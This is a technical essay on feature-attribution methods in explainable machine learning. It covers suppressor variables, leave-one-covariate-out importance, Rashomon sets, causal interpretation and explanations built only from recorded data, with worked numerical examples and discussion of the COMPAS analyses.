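A suppressor variable, such as the second sensor, helps a model only by cancelling noise in another feature. In a medical example from Haufe and colleagues, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure differs between age groups, so a model can predict the disease better from a patient's blood pressure if it also uses her age. The model then gives age a weight, even though the disease is equally common at all ages. Lighting and weather can also be suppressor variables in photographs.

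A suppressor's weight can even exceed that of the informative feature. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the outcome Y is −1 or 1 with equal probability. X1 is Y plus some noise, and X2 is only noise, which has a correlation of c with the noise in X1. If s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two noises, the weights of the best linear model have the ratio

w₂ / w₁ = −c · s₁ / s₂

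With c = 0.8 and noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the suppressor's weight is about 1.01 times as large as the other feature's, with the opposite sign. The ratio grows without limit as s₂ shrinks, so keeping only the features with the largest weights does not remove suppressors.

In the 2026 journal version of their paper, Haufe and colleagues base their criticism of explanation methods on the statistical association property. A method has this property if it satisfies

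feature j gets a non-zero score ⇒ Xⱼ and Y are not independent

where "non-zero" allows for chance fluctuations. They argue that the usual purposes of explanations all depend on it. A doctor who sees age at the top of the list, and knows that the disease has nothing to do with age, may reject a model that works perfectly. A geneticist may plan an experiment around a gene that only helped the model remove noise. A hospital may try to influence a factor that has no effect on its patients. Haufe and colleagues conclude that methods without the property cannot reliably serve any of these purposes.

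### Which methods credit a suppressor?

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for the scores that common methods give in the example with outcomes −1 and 1. Most of the methods assign importance to the suppressor. The table applies several of the same definitions to the two sensors.

| Method | What it computes | Scores for the sensors |
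|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the output | (1, 1) |
| Deletion | Increase in squared error after setting the feature's weight to zero | (2, 1) |
| Permutation importance | Increase in squared error after shuffling the feature's values | (4, 2) |
| Shapley values of R², refitted models | Average gain in the share of variance explained, with a new model for each set of features | (0.75, 0.25) |
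| Shapley values of R², one model | The same, with the weights of the full model kept throughout | (1, 0) |
| Pattern | Covariance between the feature and the output | (1, 0) |
| M-plot | Slope of the average output among real cases with a given reading | (0.5, 0) |
| FIRM | Standard deviation of that average | (0.71, 0) |

LIME, integrated gradients, counterfactual explanations and both versions of SHAP also credit the suppressor. For example, the nearest input to (2, −1) that would silence the alarm differs from it in both readings. Integrated gradients gives the second sensor a score of 0 if the baseline has the same second reading as the input, as (1, −1) did, so Wilming and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they say the method credits the suppressor for any baseline other than the input itself.

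The methods in the last four rows give the second sensor 0 because they account for which readings occur together. Pattern, M-plots and FIRM compare each reading with the model's output across real cases. The output equals Y, which is independent of the second reading, so these three methods find no relation between the output and that reading.

This only works because the model is perfect. A slightly worse model with a weight of 0.9 on the second sensor returns

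x1 + 0.9 · x2 = y − 0.1 · x2

and its output has a covariance of −0.1 with the second reading. Pattern would now credit the suppressor, and rightly so if the score is about the model's output, which really does vary with the interference. As a claim about Y, the score would be false. Haufe and colleagues accordingly say that methods of this kind have the statistical association property under well-defined conditions, not always.

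### Benchmarks with a known answer

For most real data, nobody knows which features are associated with the outcome, so researchers test explanation methods on data they generate themselves. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) used a linear problem with 64 features. Many methods assigned importance to the suppressors.

*XAI-TRIS* extended the approach to images that no linear model can classify. Each image contained a signal that determined its class, on a background of either white noise or a pattern in which neighbouring pixels were correlated. The explanations were worse at picking out the signal on the correlated backgrounds. The paper attributes this to suppressors, since a model can use the surrounding pixels to estimate the background behind the signal and subtract it.

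Other benchmarks use brain scans with artificial lesions and texts balanced by gender. Researchers are also adapting Pattern to nonlinear models. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) does this with PatternLocal, a method for explaining single predictions. Haufe and colleagues report that PatternLocal has improved results on benchmarks with nonlinear data.

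These benchmarks count an explanation as correct if it highlights features associated with the outcome. They therefore measure how well a method satisfies the statistical association property, and a method that correctly reports the model's slopes can score poorly. They also don't show how much suppressors matter outside generated data. Haufe and colleagues write that suppressors are widespread in real datasets, but they support this with examples, not measurements. *Scrutinizing XAI* says more cautiously that the effect of suppressors in practice is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields.

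### Two meanings of "uses"

One reply to this criticism is that the model does use the second sensor, since the output rises with its reading. An explanation that gives the sensor a score of 0 would leave out this dependence, so crediting the suppressor is faithful to the model. Janzing and colleagues use the same idea to argue for interventional Shapley values.

Haufe and colleagues partly agree. They write that most attribution methods aim to find the features "actually used by the model", which is what a developer looking for unused features needs. A developer who removed the second sensor because it is unrelated to Y would make the predictions worse. But they also doubt that it is clear what "using a feature" means, and the sensors show why. The statement that the model uses the second sensor can mean two things:

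- The output changes if someone changes the second reading and leaves the first alone. This is true.
- Across real cases, the output varies with the second reading. This is false, because the average output is 0 whether the second reading is 2 or −2.

The difference matters most for protected attributes. Suppose a company predicts job performance from an aptitude test. Applicants who take the test in a second language score 5 points lower than equally capable native speakers, and the two groups perform equally well in the job. A good model adds 5 points to the scores of second-language applicants. This model uses language in the first sense, since changing that entry changes the prediction, but not in the second, since the average prediction is the same for both groups. If the company deleted the adjustment, the model would use language only in the second sense.

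A regulator who sees a large score for "native language" needs to know which of these is happening. Haufe and colleagues make the same point about a hiring model that gives weight to a protected attribute. The model may be using information in the attribute, or it may be removing the attribute's influence from the other features. We can't tell which from the weight alone, so they want explanations to take into account the data as well as the model.

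They add that intervening on X2 would not even change the output. As with causal Shapley values, this depends on what X2 is. It is true if X2 is the interference itself, but not if X2 is the second sensor's measurement of it.

### Is association with the outcome required?

The claim that the second sensor carries no information about Y is also ambiguous. Its reading alone carries none, but the two readings together determine Y exactly. *Scrutinizing XAI* describes a suppressor as independent of the outcome, but dependent on it once the other feature is known.

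The statistical association property ignores this second kind of dependence, which is a problem when features interact. Suppose two gene variants each occur in half of the population, independently of each other, and people have a certain disease if they carry exactly one of the two. Half of the people with the first variant have the disease, as do half of the people without that variant, and the same is true of the second. Neither variant is associated with the disease on its own, so a method with the property cannot credit either of them, although together they determine who has the disease.

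This is a serious problem for the claim that scientific discovery requires the property, because Haufe and colleagues themselves cite discovering complex interactions between genes as an example of what people hope to do with explanations. Wilming and colleagues call their definition tentative. They acknowledge that it considers one feature at a time and that settings with interactions need a clearer definition. Whether a feature should get credit depends on whether the question is about the feature alone or about what it adds to others, so the question must be specified before deciding.

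### From a question to an estimate

Freiesleben and colleagues propose starting with a question about the world and then working out how a model can help answer it. They call this scientific inference and distinguish it from a model audit. An auditor may legitimately ask how a model responds to impossible inputs, but a scientist is interested only in properties of the model that correspond to something in the world.

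In their example, a researcher called Laura wants to know how language skills are related to mathematical skills. She has data on students in Portuguese schools, where grades run from 0 to 20. She first fits a linear model that predicts the maths grade from the Portuguese grade alone. Its coefficient is 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.91, so the expected maths grade is about three quarters of a point higher for each additional point in Portuguese. If the relation is linear, Laura can read the answer to her question directly from the coefficient.

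She then trains a neural network on all the available features. The mean squared error on test data falls from 16.0 to 8.9, but no single parameter of the network corresponds to anything about students. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the network can still represent the relation as a whole. Laura can extract the answer in five steps:

1. She states the question formally. The estimand, which is the quantity in the population that she wants to estimate, is E[Y | Xₚ], the average maths grade Y of students with a given Portuguese grade Xₚ.
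2. She checks whether the best possible model could answer it. For squared error, that model returns m(x) = E[Y | X = x], the average maths grade of students with the same values for all features. Averaging m over the students with a given Portuguese grade gives the estimand.
3. She applies the same averaging to her actual network. Small differences between the network and the best model lead to only small errors in the answer.
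4. She estimates the average from her data. Some grades are rare, so she adds copies of each student with the Portuguese grade shifted by up to three points, on the grounds that teachers' grades are imprecise anyway.
5. She quantifies the uncertainty, which has two sources. Model error arises because the network is not the best model, and estimation error arises because she has only a finite number of students to average over.

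The resulting M-plot suggests that the maths grade depends strongly on the Portuguese grade only between 8 and 17. Outside that range, the confidence intervals are too wide for her to rely on the plot. Most of the uncertainty comes from model error.

The confidence interval for both errors is valid only if the learning algorithm finds the best model on average over many training sets. Freiesleben and colleagues call this assumption strong and untestable. They obtained the variances by resampling the same data, which may make the intervals too narrow.

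The second step can also show that a model is unsuitable for the question. The model that minimizes absolute error predicts the median outcome, which generally does not determine the average. The classifier that minimizes the share of wrong labels returns only the most likely label, so it gives the same label to a patient with a 51% risk of death and one with a 99% risk. No explanation of that classifier could show how the risk depends on blood pressure.

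Laura could have skipped the network and averaged the recorded maths grades of students with each Portuguese grade. Freiesleben and colleagues think a model is mainly useful when features are easy to record but outcomes are not, for example because the outcomes lie in the future. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) says that some of the importance methods it compares are arguably too complex for finding out whether one feature is associated with the outcome. They are more useful for finding out what a feature adds to many others.

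### Alone or in addition

For the sensors, all the relevant population quantities are easy to calculate. The table gives the lowest mean squared error that any model can achieve with a given set of readings.

| Available readings | Lowest mean squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| First sensor | 0.5 |
| Second sensor | 1 |
| Both | 0 |

The first sensor reduces the error by 0.5 when used alone and by 1 when added to the second. The second sensor doesn't reduce the error when used alone, but reduces it by 0.5 when added to the first. All four numbers describe the population, not a particular model, so two researchers with enough data and good enough models will get the same results.

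The first pair of numbers measures how well each sensor predicts the signal on its own. By that measure, the second sensor is worthless, as the statistical association property requires. The second pair measures how much worse the predictions would get without each sensor, which makes it the relevant pair for someone deciding whether to pay for the second sensor.

Neither pair adds up to the total error removed, which is 1, but their average, (0.75, 0.25), does. This average is the same as the Shapley values of R² with refitted models, since the variance of Y is 1. Freiesleben and colleagues list SAGE, a score of this type, as the answer to what a feature's fair share in predicting the outcome is. For someone deciding which sensor to buy, the two separate numbers for each feature are more useful than their average.

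### Leaving a feature out

The standard way of estimating what a feature adds is leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO ("covariate" is another word for feature). *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) introduced it as a way to measure importance without assuming that the model is correct. One fits a model with all features and another without feature j, then compares their errors on new cases. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) gives the estimand as

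ψⱼ = E[ ℓ(μ₋ⱼ(X₋ⱼ), Y) − ℓ(μ(X), Y) ]

where ℓ is the error measure, μ is the best model with all features, and μ₋ⱼ is the best model without feature j. For squared error, dividing ψⱼ by the variance of Y gives the loss in R², the share of the variance that the features explain. The second sensor has ψ = 0.5.

Conditional feature importance uses only one model. It replaces the value of feature j with a random draw from its distribution given the other features, and measures how much the model's error increases. Unlike ordinary shuffling, this produces only combinations of feature values that can occur. As *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) explains, the replacement breaks the feature's link with the outcome but preserves its dependence on the other features.

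Conditional importance is 1 for the second sensor, twice its LOCO value. The model adds a randomly drawn interference to the first reading, so its error is the difference between two independent draws, each with a variance of ½ given the first reading. For the best model under squared error, conditional importance is always twice LOCO. Freiesleben and colleagues list it as a method for finding how much worse the predictions would be without a feature, but it has to be halved for this purpose. The factor of two doesn't matter if the question is only whether a feature adds anything.

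*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods* notes that LOCO requires fitting a second model, while conditional importance requires a model of the feature's distribution given all the others. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) shows that the error in conditional importance grows with the distance between the model and the best one, while the error in LOCO grows with the square of that distance. If the sensor model has a weight of 0.9 instead of 1, the conditional importance of the second sensor falls from 1 to 0.9, but its LOCO falls only from 0.5 to 0.49, as long as the model without that sensor is still the best one.

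A LOCO estimate is the average difference between the two models' errors across the test cases, so its uncertainty can be measured by the standard error of that average. For the second sensor, the differences have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.71. With 200 test cases, the standard error is 0.71/√200 ≈ 0.05, so the 95% confidence interval is about 0.5 ± 0.1.

This calculation takes the two fitted models as given. For a claim about the population, the interval must also allow for the difference between the fitted models and the best ones. For this, *Comparing Model-agnostic Feature Selection Methods through Relative Efficiency* (2025) cites a theorem by Williamson and colleagues: under suitable assumptions, the estimate is approximately normally distributed around the true value, and its standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. *Targeted Learning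 for Variable Importance* (2024) describes how Williamson and colleagues construct the intervals from the influence function, which measures how much each case shifts the estimate. It also says there is little research on the uncertainty of importance scores.

Researchers most often want to know whether a feature adds nothing, but this is harder to test. If the true value is 0, the best models with and without the feature make the same predictions, so their errors do not differ. The normal distribution in the theorem then has zero variance, and the usual confidence interval is not valid. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) attributes such problems to the quadratic nature of LOCO, which also makes it less sensitive to small model errors.

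Correlated features cause a different problem. If an engineer installs a duplicate of the first sensor, leaving out either copy doesn't make the predictions worse, so both get a LOCO value of 0. This correctly measures what each copy adds to the other features, but someone who read it as "the first sensor is irrelevant" would throw away both copies and lose the information they provide. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* changes the estimand so that the correlation no longer affects it. The confidence intervals are wider as a result, because the data contain little information about what one feature does when the other stays the same.

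A value of 0 also doesn't prove that the feature and the outcome are unrelated. *xplainfi* (2026), which presents a software package for these methods, warns that importance scores based on prediction error are not general measures of statistical dependence. For example, a drug might make patients' blood pressure vary more without changing the average. With squared error, knowing who took the drug would not improve the predictions, so the drug's LOCO value would be 0.

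### Equally accurate models

LOCO compares the best models with and without a feature, but many explanations describe only the model that someone happened to train. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) studied how much the choice of model matters in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*. They define a Rashomon set as all the models in a chosen class that predict almost as well as a reference model, meaning that their expected error exceeds the reference model's by at most a tolerance ε. The name comes from a film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event.

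They measure how much a model relies on a feature by the ratio

MR(f) = (expected error of f with the feature shuffled) / (expected error of f)

A value of 1 means shuffling doesn't change the error, and a value of 2 means it doubles the error. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest value among the models in the Rashomon set.

The range can be wide because features often contain the same information. Suppose a model predicts electricity demand from two thermometers that always agree. Demand equals the temperature plus random variation, and both have a variance of 1. Any model of the form

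f(t1, t2) = a · t1 + (1 − a) · t2

makes the same predictions on real data, with a mean squared error of 1. Shuffling the first thermometer's readings raises the error to 1 + 2a². The model's reliance on this thermometer is therefore 1 if a = 0, 1.5 if a = ½ and 3 if a = 1. Nothing in the data favours one of these models over the others, so the value for a particular model reflects choices made in training, not anything about electricity demand. The range also depends on which models the class allows. With a = 2, the second thermometer gets a weight of −1, the predictions are still the same, and reliance on the first thermometer rises to 9.

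Real networks show similar differences. In *XAI-TRIS*, several types of network all classified more than 80% of the images correctly, but their explanations differed.

The suppressor problem is separate from this one. Only one linear model recovers the signal perfectly from the two sensors, and it gives weight to the second sensor, the suppressor. Any linear model with a mean squared error of at most 0.1 must give that sensor a weight between about 0.55 and 1.45. Looking at all good linear models instead of one therefore doesn't remove the suppressor, because a linear model needs it to predict well.

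Fisher and colleagues hope that model class reliance describes the prediction problem itself and not one analyst's choices. It can also help outsiders examine a proprietary model they cannot inspect, such as COMPAS, which American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Fisher and colleagues trained a flexible class of models to predict the COMPAS score from criminal records. They calculated how strongly any accurate model in this class could rely on race and sex, and concluded that race, sex and possible stand-ins for them were probably not the dominant factors in the score.

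This conclusion follows only if at least one of the accurate models relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does. It also rules out only a dominant influence, so it doesn't show that COMPAS treats defendants of different races equally.

### When the outcome would change too

We cannot infer what would happen if someone changed a feature in the world from an estimate of how much it adds to the prediction alone, even if the estimate is perfect. Laura's M-plot shows that students with better Portuguese grades tend to have better maths grades, but not whether tutoring in Portuguese would improve their maths. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that papers on causal explanations, such as those by Janzing and colleagues and by Heskes and colleagues, usually study causal effects on the model's prediction, which may not be effects on the outcome.

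Without the first sensor, the error rises from 0 to 1, the worst possible result for this task. Yet tampering with the sensor doesn't change the signal, because the signal causes the reading. Haufe and colleagues warn that advice based on counterfactual explanations can fail in the same way. Treating a symptom changes the model's prediction but doesn't cure the disease that causes the symptom.

No amount of data on the sensors would reveal this. Suppose that X1 and X2 are instead the monthly changes in two bank accounts, and that Y = X1 + X2 is the change in the owner's total wealth. The variables could have the same joint distribution as before, with the same best model and importance scores. But now an extra 1 paid into the second account raises Y by 1, so X2 is a cause of Y. The two are still statistically independent, because the first account tends to fall when the second rises. Haufe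 and colleagues' statement that suppressors have no causal association with the outcome therefore depends on how the data in their examples arise.

Freiesleben and colleagues describe three situations in which an explanation can still support a causal claim. In one, the features cause the outcome and are causally independent of each other. In another, the training data include the results of interventions, and the training method makes the model predict accurately under interventions too.

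A partial dependence plot sets one feature to a given value in every record and averages the model's outputs. This average equals the effect of setting the feature to that value in the world if the model is the best possible one and the other features meet the backdoor criterion. The criterion requires that the other features account for all common causes of the feature and the outcome, and that none of them is an effect of the feature.

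Suppose doctors give older patients a higher dose of a drug, and age also affects their risk of death. If age is the only common cause and the model uses only age and dose, the plot for the dose shows its causal effect. If the model also uses a blood value that the drug changes, the plot can be wrong because part of the drug's effect may pass through that value. In the sensor example, the plot for the interference rises by 1 per unit even though the interference has no effect on the signal. The criterion is not met because the model's other feature, the first sensor's reading, is an effect of the interference.

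## Can an explanation's meaning rest on observed data alone?

LIME, interventional Shapley values and strict sufficient reasons all depend on what the model returns for inputs that nobody has recorded. One proposed remedy is to limit explanations to recorded cases and the model's predictions for them. Anyone with the records could then check an explanation without inventing inputs or even running the model.

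Eight recorded cases with two yes-or-no features are enough to test this proposal:

| Number of cases | A | B | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model returns A and ignores B. The records aren't enough to establish this, because they contain no case with A = 0 and B = 1. "Every recorded case with B = 1 got an output of 1" is a claim of the proposed kind. It is true, and checking it requires looking at four cases.

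### Rules without a recorded exception

Rudin and Shaposhnik (2019), in *Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, start from a common failure. A bank refuses a customer credit and explains that her credit history is no longer than ten years, but another customer with a short history gets a loan. They want rules that no past case can contradict, and set three conditions:

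- Relevance: the rule applies to the customer and gives the prediction that the model gave her.
- Global consistency: the model made the same prediction for every recorded case that the rule covers.
- Interpretability: the rule has a form that people can understand, such as a short list of thresholds.

*An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) gives an example from data released by FICO, an American credit-scoring company. The model predicts a high risk of default for all 700 people with an external risk estimate below 63 and a net revolving burden (card balances as a percentage of the credit limit) above 73. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) describes a hypothetical complaint that such a rule prevents: "That other person also satisfied the rule but he wasn't denied a loan".

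To find a rule for yes-or-no features, the algorithm starts from the conditions that are true of the customer. Each condition excludes some of the people who got the opposite prediction, and the rule is consistent if its conditions together exclude all of them. Finding the shortest such rule is a version of the minimum set cover problem. That problem is NP-hard, but Rudin and Shaposhnik report that standard solvers are fast enough in practice. Their general method also rewards support, the number of recorded cases that the rule covers, by maximising

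wₛ · (support) − w_c · (number of conditions)

With wₛ = 1 and w_c = 10, for example, removing a condition is worth losing up to ten cases.

Support matters most when someone applies the rule to new cases. If 700 randomly drawn cases all satisfied a rule fixed in advance, one could be 95% confident that exceptions make up less than 0.43% of such cases in the population. For the four cases with B = 1, the corresponding limit is 53%. In practice, one should be less confident than this, because an algorithm that searches many rules will find some without exceptions by luck. *Explaining with Greater Support* (2023) points out that rules without exceptions can also be hard to find, and proposes tolerating some exceptions so that a rule can cover more cases.

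Rudin and Shaposhnik call their rules "summary-explanations" because the rules don't show how the model works. A rule about the length of credit histories can be true even if the model doesn't use that feature. They also give the example of race, which is correlated with age and criminal history in American data on reoffending. A statement about race can therefore summarise a model's predictions reasonably well even if the model never receives anyone's race. They think the news organisation ProPublica mistook this kind of summary for an account of how COMPAS works when it accused the model of bias.

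### Sufficient reasons from a dataset

Researchers who study sufficient reasons arrived at a similar idea. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, require a reason to hold only for recorded cases. A set of features S is then sufficient for the prediction f(x) if

f(y) = f(x) for every recorded case y with y_S = x_S

In the observed data, A = 1 and B = 1 are each sufficient for the case (1, 1). For (0, 0), A = 0 is sufficient but B = 0 is not, because (1, 0) has the same value of B and a different output. Over all possible inputs, B = 1 is not sufficient for (1, 1), since the model returns 0 for (0, 1). In general, every reason that holds for all inputs also holds in the observed data, but a reason can hold in the observed data without holding for all inputs.

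Dataset-based reasons take much less time to compute than strict ones. According to earlier work by Cooper and Amgoud, checking a reason against m cases with n features takes time proportional to m · n, and finding a minimal one takes time proportional to m · n². These bounds hold for any model because the algorithm uses only the recorded predictions.

The extra reasons can conflict, however. B = 1 is a reason for the output 1, and A = 0 is a reason for the output 0, but the input (0, 1) satisfies both. Amgoud and colleagues study ten desirable properties of explanation methods and prove that some combinations are impossible. The most important result, which generalises an earlier one by Amgoud, is that no method can always have these four:

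- Feasibility: a reason contains only feature values of the case it explains.
- Success: every recorded case gets at least one reason.
- Irreducibility: no reason contains a feature that it could do without in the dataset.
- Coherence: no possible input satisfies reasons for two different predictions.

Three observed cases are enough to prove that reasons based on observed data alone can conflict. Suppose a model puts (0, 1) in class 0, (1, 0) in class 1 and (0, 0) in class 2. Given only these cases, the only minimal reason for the first prediction is that the second feature is 1, and the only minimal reason for the second is that the first feature is 1. The input (1, 1) satisfies both reasons, although they are reasons for different classes.

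Amgoud and colleagues show the same problem in a dataset of 101 zoo animals with 16 features each. An antelope is a mammal because it gives milk, and a crow is a bird because it has feathers. Both reasons hold for all the recorded animals, but an animal with milk and feathers would have to be in both classes.

They propose two ways of restoring coherence. The first keeps only "irrefutable" reasons, meaning those that do not conflict with any other reason. This can make explanations very long. One irrefutable reason for the antelope has 14 features, none of which can be left out. It can also discard good reasons along with bad ones. Among the eight cases, it removes both B = 1 and A = 0 because they conflict. The case (0, 0) is then left with the longer reason "A = 0 and B = 0", although A = 0 alone determines the model's output for every possible input where A = 0.

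The second solution builds a decision tree that agrees with the model on every recorded case and takes the reasons from the tree. The antelope's reason is milk again, and the crow's is feathers without milk. These reasons are short and coherent, but many trees agree with the same records and differ elsewhere. Amgoud and colleagues acknowledge that the choice among them is essentially arbitrary. The coherence therefore comes from the chosen tree and may not reflect the original model.

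If one property has to go, Amgoud and colleagues would give up irreducibility. Laws that grant people an explanation are a reason to keep success, and the need to avoid wrong explanations is a reason to keep coherence. But two reasons can be incoherent even when both are true of the data. The statements about milk and feathers are both true of the 101 animals, and they conflict only when someone uses them to classify a new animal. Coherence is therefore essential for forecasts but not for a summary of past cases.

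### Cohort Shapley

The same approach can produce scores. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2022), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, argue that users cannot trust an explanation based on inputs such as a person who graduated from high school before being born. Their method, cohort Shapley, uses the value function

v(S) = average output for the recorded cases that are similar to x on every feature in S

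and applies the usual Shapley formula to it. The user decides what counts as similar for each feature, such as belonging to the same age band. The group of similar cases is the cohort. Without any known features, the cohort is the whole dataset. If similar means identical, this is the observational Shapley value with the recorded cases as the data distribution.

For the case (1, 1), the average output is 5/8 = 0.625 with no features known. It rises to 1 if either A or B is known, and stays at 1 if both are. Each feature therefore gets

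½ · (1 − 0.625) + ½ · (1 − 1) = 0.1875

If B is instead filled in without regard to A, as in the interventional version, A gets 0.375 and B gets 0.

Mase and colleagues accept that cohort Shapley can credit a feature the model ignores, and they consider this an advantage when assessing fairness. They agree that telling a loan applicant to change such a feature would be bad advice. But like Frye and colleagues, they want explanations to reveal when other features stand in for a protected one.

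They applied cohort Shapley to the COMPAS scores of 5,278 Black and White defendants in Florida. They had only the predictions, not the algorithm, and race was not an input to COMPAS. When they explained the predictions, race had a positive Shapley value for every Black defendant and a negative one for every White defendant. They then explained the prediction errors, counting 1 for someone who reoffended but was predicted not to, −1 for someone who was predicted to reoffend but didn't, and 0 for a correct prediction. Race contributed −0.036 on average for Black defendants and 0.054 for White defendants. By this measure, Black defendants reoffended less often than predicted and White defendants more often.

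The results concern how the predictions and errors relate to race in these records, so they don't contradict the finding of Rudin and others that COMPAS scores depend on race only through age and criminal history. Mase and colleagues also warn that the data are probably inadequate for judging the merits of COMPAS. The scores from Mase and colleagues would support the claim that the errors differ by race, but not the claim that the algorithm uses race, a misreading that Rudin and Shaposhnik warn about.

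### A definition based on the distribution

In *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (AAAI 2026), Li and Ting (2025) want to make the use of real data part of the definition of feature attribution. Their definition assumes that the explained case x, the dataset X and the training data all come from the same distribution P. An attribution gives each feature a score for how strongly its value in x influenced the classifier towards the prediction. The method must compute the scores directly from the unmodified dataset, and a score is valid if and only if P supports it. In practice, the method may not use off-distribution inputs.

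LIME fails this standard because it fits its linear model to randomly altered copies of the input. The usual implementations of SHAP fail because they combine feature values from different cases. DLIME, a variant of LIME, meets the standard because it fits a linear model to a cluster of real cases. MAPLE and SLISE also meet it because they choose neighbours from the dataset, as do Shapley values calculated by retraining the classifier for every subset of features. Li and Ting dismiss the Shapley method as computationally infeasible and criticise DLIME, MAPLE and SLISE for using only part of the data.

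Their own method, DFAX, compares how common the feature's value is in the predicted class and in the other classes:

score of feature s = p(xₛ | predicted class) − p(xₛ | all other classes)

The classes here are the model's predictions, not the recorded outcomes. For the case (1, 1), A = 1 occurs in all five cases where the model outputs 1 and in none of the three where it outputs 0, so A gets 1 − 0 = 1. B = 1 occurs in four of the five and none of the three, so B gets 0.8 − 0 = 0.8.

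These figures use exact frequencies. For continuous features, DFAX estimates how densely the recorded values lie around xₛ, and the user must choose how quickly a case's weight falls with distance. In Li and Ting's main version, the parameter controlling this ranged from 0.001 to 10,000 across the datasets. As with LIME's neighbourhood, a score has no definite meaning unless this setting is given.

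The table compares the three kinds of score for all the recorded cases. Each pair gives the score of A, then that of B.

| Case | Cohort Shapley | Shapley with independent background | DFAX with exact frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.1875, 0.1875 | 0.375, 0 | 1, 0.8 |
| (1, 0) | 0.5625, −0.1875 | 0.375, 0 | 1, −0.8 |
| (0, 0) | −0.4375, −0.1875 | −0.625, 0 | 1, 0.8 |

Both data-based methods credit B in every case, even though the model ignores it. For (1, 0), they count B = 0 against a prediction it couldn't have affected. These scores are correct as statements about the data. B = 0 is typical of cases where the output is 0, and someone who learned only that B = 0 would lower their expected output from 0.625 to 0.25.

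Cohort Shapley also meets Li and Ting's definition, since it uses only unmodified data. But it rates A and B equally for (1, 1), while DFAX rates A higher. The definition restricts what a method may use to compute a score but doesn't define "influence", so it doesn't determine what the score means. DFAX has a clear meaning because its formula specifies which two frequencies or densities to compare, but it is doubtful whether the difference between them should be called the feature's influence on the classifier.

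### Experiments on ten datasets

Li and Ting tested DFAX on tabular data, film reviews, gene measurements and small images, with a different classifier or dataset each time. They used two scores. For the deletion score, they replaced features with random numbers, starting with those rated most important, and recorded the classifier's probability for the original class. A good ranking should make the probability fall quickly, which gives a low score. For the insertion score, they put the features back in the same order, and a good ranking should give a high score.

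They compared two versions of DFAX, which estimate densities differently, with five other methods and a random ranking. These are the averages over the ten datasets:

| Method | Meets the definition? | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFAX, Gaussian kernel | Yes | 0.324 | 0.771 |
| DFAX, SiNNE | Yes | 0.334 | 0.747 |
| DLIME | Yes | 0.460 | 0.661 |
| SHAP | No | 0.525 | 0.546 |
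| LINEX | No | 0.529 | 0.633 |
| SLISE | Yes | 0.546 | 0.607 |
| MAPLE | Yes | 0.567 | 0.580 |
| Random ranking | – | 0.571 | 0.584 |

LINEX is a local linear method, used here with random perturbations. DFAX had the best result on nine of the ten datasets by both measures and performed about as well as DLIME on the tenth. DFAX was also the fastest method on the three datasets for which Li and Ting report running times.

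In a separate test, a classifier used 314 genes to predict the tissue type of 527 cells from a breast tumour. For each cell, Li and Ting kept the half of the genes that an explanation rated highest and replaced the rest with random values. With DFAX, 95.6% of the predictions stayed the same, compared with 79.5% with DLIME.

Li and Ting attribute DFAX's success partly to its use of unmodified data, but their results don't isolate this factor. LINEX does not meet the definition, yet it has better average scores than SLISE and MAPLE, which do. MAPLE's insertion score is slightly worse than a random ranking's. The comparison with SHAP is also uneven, because Li and Ting limited SHAP to 100 background cases to keep its running time manageable, while DFAX used the entire training set.

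The tests also depend on off-distribution inputs, which the definition excludes, such as a film review or tumour cell with half its features replaced by random numbers. Li and Ting reply that they modify cases only to evaluate explanations, not to produce them. That keeps DFAX within the definition, but it doesn't explain why the model's response to such inputs should be a good test if its behaviour there is irrelevant. They also chose the settings of DFAX and several competitors using deletion and insertion scores on other cases, so DFAX was tuned to perform well on off-distribution inputs.

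Even a perfect result would not confirm the scores, because the tests use only the order of the features. For the case (1, 1), DFAX correctly ranks A first, so it would do well even though it gives 0.8 to a feature that has no effect on the output. Like Bordt and colleagues, Mase and colleagues don't expect competitions of this kind to settle which attribution method is right.

### The combination that nobody recorded

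A second model returns 1 if A or B is 1, and 0 otherwise. Its predictions match the first model's in all eight cases, so any explanation based only on the records must be the same for both. But B = 1 guarantees an output of 1 only in the second model, whose interventional Shapley values for (1, 1) are 0.1875 for each feature. The records cannot show whether B matters in this way, but running the model once on (0, 1) would show it, because the first model returns 0 and the second returns 1.

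Whether this matters depends on why the combination is missing. Suppose A = 1 means a person has children and B = 1 means her first child is a boy, as in an example from Mase and colleagues. A person with A = 0 and B = 1 can't exist, so the difference between the models will never affect anyone. Now suppose A = 1 means a person has a mortgage and B = 1 means she has home insurance. Someone who owns her house outright may well have insurance, and the difference could affect her if she applies to the bank. The eight rows are identical in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires knowledge from outside the dataset.

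Li and Ting reply that a model's behaviour over all possible inputs matters little in practice, since people mainly want to understand it on the kind of data it was built for. This is convincing for impossible inputs, such as childless people with a firstborn son, but less convincing for possible but rare ones, such as the high-income applicants from a disadvantaged group in Potyka and colleagues' example. Mase and colleagues concede that possible but unrecorded inputs could have good uses, but consider it exceedingly difficult to tell from a sample which unrecorded inputs are possible. They prefer to exclude all unrecorded inputs, which also prevents a provider from manipulating the explanation by changing the model's outputs for artificial inputs.

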